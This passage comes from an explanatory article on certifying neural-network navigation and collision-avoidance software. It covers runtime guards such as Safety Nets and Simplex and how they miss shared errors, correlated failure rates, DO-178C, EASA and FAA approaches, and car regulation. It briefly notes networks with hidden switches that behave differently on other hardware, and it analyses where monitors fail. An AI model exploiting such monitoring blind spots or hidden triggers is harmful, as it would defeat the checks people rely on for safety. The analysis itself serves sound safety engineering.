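This approach requires a much harder calculation. Using all five inputs would have produced nearly 37 billion boxes, so Damour and colleagues considered only encounters without vertical separation, with one speed for each aircraft. That left 304,000 boxes. A fast but incomplete verifier took about 15 minutes per set of networks, and complete verifiers took two to three days to check the boxes it left undecided. Christensen and colleagues also fixed both speeds, but covered eight values of the time to closest approach.

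The two versions also use memory differently. Christensen and colleagues report that the best 2021 networks matched the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time and took up 122 and 218 MB, while the stored table entries took up only 162 and 39 kB. In the 2026 vertical system, the corrections take up nearly all the space.

### A guard that copies the table's mistakes

Both versions need a complete reference table, because engineers can't store a correction without knowing the right answer. No such table exists for a network that interprets camera images, so a Safety Net can't help it recognise pedestrians.

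The table also has to be right. Christensen and colleagues call their system "100% correct", but this means only that it matches the table. Boniol and colleagues used their exact graphs to check the ACAS Xu tables against the ten properties from the Reluplex study. Four failed for at least one of the five tables. One of the four was the rule that the system should never advise a strong turn when vertical separation is large.

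Some of the failures may be harmless, because several of the properties originally applied only to particular networks. Boniol and colleagues ask whether the table or the properties should be treated as correct. A Safety Net chooses the table, so if a network avoided a needless strong turn that the table advises, its safety net would put the turn back.

### A Mars rover and a car with two drivers

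Mars rovers allow a slower kind of check, because engineers can examine a plan before the vehicle moves. On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover followed routes that a language model had planned. According to NASA's announcement the following January, Anthropic's Claude analysed images and slope data from orbit, identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and laid out waypoints. Before sending the commands to Mars, engineers ran them through a simulation of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables. The rover drove 210 m on the first day and 246 m on the second.

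Unlike in Simplex, the check took place before the drive, when people could still change the plan. The check covers only hazards that the simulation includes, so it could miss a rock too small to show up in images from orbit. Two successful drives are also very little evidence of reliability. By the calculation behind the rule of three, they are consistent with a failure rate of up to 78%. The drives do show that engineers can use a plan from a language model without trusting the model, provided they have time to test the plan.

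A car has to check its plans while driving. At the CES trade show in January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA with two complete sets of driving software. One is Alpamayo, a learned model that turns camera images into driving decisions. The other is a conventional stack, a chain of separate modules whose decisions engineers can trace. A safety evaluator lets Alpamayo drive when it can handle the situation with high confidence. Otherwise, the conventional stack takes over.

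The arrangement resembles Simplex, but a conventional driving stack is complex. It has to recognise other road users, which usually takes neural networks, so nobody can prove that it is safe in every state from which it might have to take over. The guard also depends on a measure of confidence, and networks can be confident when they are wrong. Huang described the system in a keynote, which is evidence of how Nvidia designed it but not of how well it works.

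### What a guard can't detect

A guard can only use the data it gets from its sensors and perception software. Suppose a network misses a pedestrian, and the guard gets its list of obstacles from the same network. The pedestrian isn't on the list, so the guard's braking rule lets the car accelerate. The car hits the pedestrian even though the rule and its code are both correct.

A separate sensor can help the guard. A laser scanner can detect that something solid is 12 m ahead without identifying it, which is much easier than recognising a pedestrian. This partly answers Cofer's question about whether a guard can be simpler than the network. But the scanner can't read a sign that closes a ramp, and it doesn't help if the brakes are weaker than the braking rule assumes.

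Even separate monitors can pass errors to each other. In the taxiing system, the camera monitor's estimate resets the position of the satellite monitor, and the motion-sensor monitor starts from the best estimate of the other two. If the camera monitor mistook another painted line for the centreline, all three could give the same wrong position. The camera monitor and the network both depend on images, so low sun could cause errors in both at the same time.

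### The cost of needless overrides

A guard that has to be safe in the worst case will sometimes reject a good command. One designed for weak brakes and pedestrians who may step out at any moment will slow the car on many streets where nothing would have happened, but one designed for milder conditions will miss more real dangers.

Even rare mistakes add up because the guard runs so often. A guard that checks one command per second and wrongly rejects one in 10,000 will override the network about once every 2.8 hours. That may be acceptable if the fallback only slows the car slightly. But if the fallback is an emergency stop, another vehicle may hit the car from behind, and an aircraft that stops on a runway may block another that is landing.

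The altitude filter on the ispace lander was a simple check of this kind, and it led to the crash by overriding when it didn't need to. Engineers therefore have to verify the system's behavior after an override as carefully as the decision to override.

### Why failure rates can't simply be multiplied

It is tempting to multiply the network's failure rate by the guard's, but the result is correct only if the failures are independent.

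John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had 27 programmers separately write a program from the same specification, then ran all 27 versions on a million test cases. Individually, the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same test in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced, because the programmers had found the same inputs difficult.

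A network and a hand-written guard are more different from each other than two programs written from the same specification, so they may share fewer mistakes. However, some conditions are difficult for both. Suppose low sun affects 1% of encounters, and the network and the guard each fail in 10% of those and never otherwise:

```
network fails:                    1% * 10%         =  1 in 1,000
guard fails:                      1% * 10%         =  1 in 1,000
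both fail, by multiplication:     1/1,000 * 1/1,000 =  1 in 1,000,000
both fail, in fact:               1% * 10% * 10%   =  1 in 10,000
```

The true rate at which both fail together is 100 times higher than the product of their separate failure rates, even though neither component influences the other and their failures in low sun are independent. If the glare that misled one always misled the other, they would fail together in one encounter out of 1,000, and the guard would catch none of the network's failures.

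A guard should be judged by how often it fails when the network has failed. Engineers can estimate this rate by replaying the network's known mistakes to the guard, or by planting faults, as the taxiing team did. Neither method covers undiscovered mistakes. A good network also makes so few mistakes that engineers may need millions of ordinary encounters to collect enough for a useful estimate.

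## What aviation and road regulators accept as evidence

A company that has proved, tested or guarded its navigation software still has to satisfy a regulator. Aviation regulators want the evidence before the software flies, while American road regulators step in if something goes wrong but otherwise let manufacturers judge their own cars.

### How DO-178C sets the amount of evidence

The FAA and EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, both accept DO-178C as the software standard for aircraft. Engineers first work out the worst thing that could happen if the software failed. The severity of that outcome determines the software's assurance level, which sets how many objectives they have to meet.

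| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous, with serious injuries or a few deaths | 69 | Branches |
| C | Major, with much less margin for safety | 62 | Statements |
| D | Minor, such as slightly more work for the crew | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

An objective might be to show that the code follows the design, or that the software handles invalid inputs. Somebody other than the author has to check 30 of the 71 objectives at level A, but only two at level D.

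Nobody can test software for long enough to confirm a target of one failure in a billion hours, so DO-178C's software levels are not failure rates. The standard is based on the assumption that software developed and checked as carefully as it requires is unlikely to contain a dangerous fault. That seems reasonable, and the record of certified software supports it, but the standard gives no figure for how often level A software fails.

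### Where a trained network doesn't fit

DO-178C relies on engineers being able to state what the software will do before they build it. They start with a high-level requirement, such as warning the crew about aircraft on a collision course, and break it down into low-level requirements that a programmer can code directly, such as comparing an altitude difference with a threshold. For a network that spots aircraft in camera images, engineers can still write the high-level requirement, but nobody can write the low-level ones, so engineers use training images instead. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that the behaviour of such systems may be hard to describe fully by breaking down requirements.

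The standard also assumes that reviewers can trace code to requirements. In a network, no single weight corresponds to a particular requirement, so reviewers can't use tracing to find behaviour that the requirements don't call for.

Coverage doesn't help them find such behaviour either, because a developer could meet the level A objective for a network's code with a single test.

The problems with tracing and coverage matter much less at level D, where developers have to test the software against its high-level requirements but don't have to trace the source code or measure coverage. At every level, the program that multiplies the weights and inputs is ordinary code and can follow DO-178C as usual, but the weights need some other kind of evidence.

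### Europe: checking how the network learned

EASA requires what it calls learning assurance. Developers have to show that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the trained network performs well enough, including on inputs that weren't in its training data and on inputs with small disturbances.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. Requirements become more detailed down one side, and tests work back up to the whole system on the other. Learning assurance adds another V for the data and the training, which makes a W. In outline, the steps are:

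```
state the requirements and the operating conditions
   collect, label and check the data
   train the network
test the trained network on separate data
   convert it for the aircraft's computer
   check that the conversion didn't harm it
test the whole system against the requirements
```

Developers have to define what counts as complete, accurate and representative data, and check their data against that definition. They also record how they produced each version of the network, so an auditor can trace it to a particular dataset and training run. These records replace some of the lost traceability, but they don't show why the network gives a particular answer.

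The check after conversion matters because a network can behave differently on another computer, as the networks with hidden switches did. Testing the converted network on the aircraft's hardware would reveal the difference.

The data checks are less reassuring because they depend on the list of operating conditions. A dataset can pass every check without containing an example of a high white trailer against a bright sky.

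According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept only neural networks trained offline on labelled examples, and none at level A or B, the levels for the most critical functions. It also won't lower a network's level because the network is a small part of a larger system. These limits would probably exclude a collision-avoidance network, since a wrong advisory can steer one aircraft into another.

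### What a bound on generalisation can show

One of EASA's objectives calls for a bound on generalisation, which is a limit on how much worse the network can do in use than it did on the available data. The simplest bound uses `n` test examples that played no part in training. With 99% confidence,

`error in use ≤ error on the test data + √(ln(100) / (2n))`

With 10,000 examples, the last term is about 1.5 percentage points. A network that gets 1% of them wrong should therefore get no more than about 2.5% wrong in use.

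Developers can also calculate a bound from the training data, but they then have to allow for the fact that training chose the weights to suit those examples. If training could have produced any of `N` different networks, the bound becomes

`error in use ≤ error on the training data + √((ln N + ln(100)) / (2n))`

A network the size of an ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights. If each takes 32 bits, there are 2⁴¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible networks, and `ln N` is about 288,000. With a million training examples, the last term is 38 percentage points, which makes the bound nearly useless. With 100 million examples, it is still 3.8 points. Researchers have found tighter bounds for some networks, but using a separate test set is usually easier.

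Like the rule of three, both formulas apply only if the examples are independent and come from the same source as the inputs the network receives in use. They also limit only the average error, so a network could meet the bound and still fail every time in some rare situation. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA expects applicants to combine such theory with extensive tests on varied and difficult data. The EU's Horizon Europe programme funded the MLEAP research project to look for practical methods.

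### How far the European rules have got

EASA's guidance on AI is still provisional. It sorts AI systems by how much authority people give them, on a scale separate from assurance levels A to E. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems can act under a person's supervision, and Level 3 systems act with little or no human involvement. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers only Levels 1 and 2, and EASA states there that the guidance is not yet definitive or detailed.

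EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds Level 3, reinforcement learning, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from an explicit store of knowledge. EASA still described it as a proposal in September.

According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post that summarises the draft's opening chapters, Issue 03 would also introduce credit for a "net safety benefit". If a system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower the system's required assurance level by one step. The reduction would not be available where a failure could be catastrophic, and an EASA board would judge each case. This would be a significant change, because certifiers have traditionally considered only the harm a system can do when it fails.

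EASA is developing binding rules separately. In November 2025, it proposed general requirements for trustworthy AI that would apply the EU's AI Act to aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A further proposal will adapt the requirements to individual areas of aviation. The Act's duties for AI in safety components start in August 2028, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that for aircraft and cars they apply mainly through each sector's own laws.

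EASA had expected to approve its first AI systems by the end of 2025. Its AI programme manager later said an AI system for detecting other aircraft might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. EASA's conference paper of September 2026 doesn't mention any approved system.

### America: a network that recommends a cruising altitude

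The FAA began by assessing products individually. If the existing rules don't fit a new technology, a company can propose what evidence it will supply, and the FAA records the agreement in a document called an issue paper.

Collins Aerospace used this process for a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs a lot of computing. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, so the function is only level D. Kyle Ford of Collins told a conference panel that the function wasn't a new capability and that the aim was to test the certification path. Evans (2025) reports in *Certifying the Future* that the company worked with the FAA for over a year.

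Collins described the network's design, the conditions in which it would operate, where the training data came from and how the training worked. It also supplied test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA then approved an issue paper setting out how this evidence could satisfy the rules. The network had to meet all the requirements of level D, even though it was only one part of a larger program.

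Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude that networks can be certified under existing processes. The case supports that for level D, where DO-178C's requirements are lightest. It's weaker evidence for more critical functions, both because their requirements are stricter and because Collins already had an algorithm that calculates the right answer. Its engineers could compare the network with that algorithm on as many simulated flights as they liked, but no such algorithm exists for recognising a runway in fog.

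### What the FAA wants to know about the finished network

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to set requirements for each and then show that the deployed system meets them. The last column gives an example for the ACAS Xu networks, which have not been through this process.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible evidence for ACAS Xu |
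|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data | Share of table entries on which the network agrees |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its intended conditions | Advice given within and beyond 60,760 feet |
| Expected error | Statistical estimate of the error in use | Wrong advisories in realistic encounters |
| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good the output is | An upper limit on the error as well as an estimate |
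| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes | Effect of an intruder passing directly behind |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Range of speeds, distances and angles in the table |

Verifiers could supply much of the evidence about sensitivity, including proofs for networks with only five inputs. The list leaves out the closed loop, so engineers would need to analyse that separately.

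### The joint standard and the argument over process

Since 2019, a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been writing a common standard, which will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. SAE International and EUROCAE's August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, describe a draft that covers only networks trained offline on labelled examples, at level C or below. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee hasn't agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

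The work has taken longer than planned. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but in October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Documents with worked examples and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027. The delay matters to EASA because it wants the standard in time for its own rules.

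The FAA has a more basic objection, which is that the draft puts too much emphasis on how developers made the network and too little on evaluating the finished network.

The good and bad networks for the robot looking for its charging station differed only in their random starting weights, so an auditor who checked only the training process could not have told them apart. Hand-written code has this problem to a lesser degree, because reviewers also read the finished code.

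But evaluating the finished network also depends on process. An excellent test score means little if the test photos come from the same drives as the training photos or the labels are wrong, so somebody has to check how the developers assembled the test set. SAE International and EUROCAE also describe their draft as performance-based, with thresholds the network has to meet. The dispute is therefore about emphasis, and the FAA's list could fit inside the joint standard as requirements for the finished network.

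### Cars: approval by the maker or by the state

In the United States, car makers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the road safety agency, NHTSA, doesn't approve designs before sale. The standards deal mostly with equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and don't set objectives for driving software like those DO-178C sets for aircraft software. Some states require permits for driverless cars. NHTSA can investigate a suspected defect and order a recall, which for software often means an over-the-air update.

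This lets companies improve their software quickly, but some of the evidence comes from failures on public roads. For example, Waymo's school-bus fault became known only after its cars had encountered real school buses. An aviation regulator would have expected a test with a stopped school bus before the release.

Companies can fill part of the gap with a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, together with the evidence for each step. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. It doesn't prescribe a particular design or a pass mark. For the delivery robot, part of a safety case might look like this:

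```
claim: the robot never drives into a stationary obstacle
   the braking rule is safe            evidence: proof
   the code follows the rule           evidence: code analysis
   the laser never overstates distance evidence: sensor tests
   the brakes always achieve 5 m/s²    evidence: tests on dry and wet ground
```

Setting the argument out in steps makes the problem with ice easier to see. The last step includes the word "always", but the evidence covers only dry and wet ground. The company can test the robot on ice, use a lower braking rate, or keep the robot indoors in freezing weather. A safety case can also combine very different kinds of evidence, so it suits vehicles that use both neural networks and hand-written code.

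The weakness of a safety case is that the company making the argument also wants to sell the vehicle. A reviewer can check the steps in the argument but may not notice a missing one. UL 4600 includes long lists of hazards to consider and calls for independent assessment, which should help with known hazards but less with those nobody has anticipated.

In Europe, a national authority must approve a type of car before its maker can sell it, usually under regulations agreed at the United Nations. UN Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and brake while the driver remains responsible. Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. UN negotiators have also worked on broader rules for automated driving that combine a safety case with audits of the manufacturer, tests, and monitoring once the cars are on the road.

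Even when a regulator approves a system in advance, outsiders may be unable to judge the evidence. The Netherlands approved Tesla's FSD Supervised in April 2026 under Regulation 171, but the Dutch regulator sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026). An EU-wide vote was due in October. In the United States, Tesla blacked out the software version and the description of events in its reports on two fatal crashes with driver assistance switched on. Independent researchers can't see those details, though they can download Waymo's crash data.

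### The old standard, a new one, or behaviour alone

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants regulators to certify AI "to the same standards as any other system in civil aviation". It argues in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a system whose workings people can't follow is unsuitable for safety-critical work. Applying the same standards is attractive because passengers face the same danger whether a fault is in hand-written code or in a neural network's weights.

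Holding neural networks to "the same standards" as hand-written code could mean applying DO-178C as written, which would rule out nearly all networks above level D, including any that might be safer than the code they replace. It could also mean requiring the same level of safety, but regulators would then have to decide what evidence would show that and write a new standard.

Ford, at Collins, would judge a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, however engineers built it. He argues that pilots care whether a system works and whether it alerts them when it fails. This is convincing for a function that recommends a cruising altitude, since a poor recommendation wastes fuel and the pilot can ignore it. It's much less convincing at level A, where engineers would have to show a failure rate of one in a billion hours from behaviour alone. Certified code doesn't have to pass that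 test either, but people trust it partly because they can read it. A network judged only by its behaviour would lack that support.

A proof can fill some of the gap for collision-avoidance networks, but not for camera networks, which lack a clear specification.

Supporters of a new standard say that networks need evidence that DO-178C doesn't require, especially about data. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year research project, recommends standards and certification processes specific to AI. The regulators and the joint committee have largely accepted this argument for the lower levels. For levels A and B, they haven't agreed on what a new standard should contain. A document that only listed more training steps would not answer the FAA's objection.

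EASA has proposed giving credit for net safety benefit. Holding back a network that would prevent more accidents than it causes also leads to deaths, but to show this benefit, a developer would need evidence from operation before the network is allowed to operate. According to mefby, the draft suggests "shadow operations", in which the network runs on real flights without controlling anything. This would reveal many mistakes without putting passengers at risk. But the aircraft would still follow the pilot's decisions, so the recordings would not show where the network's own decisions would have led.
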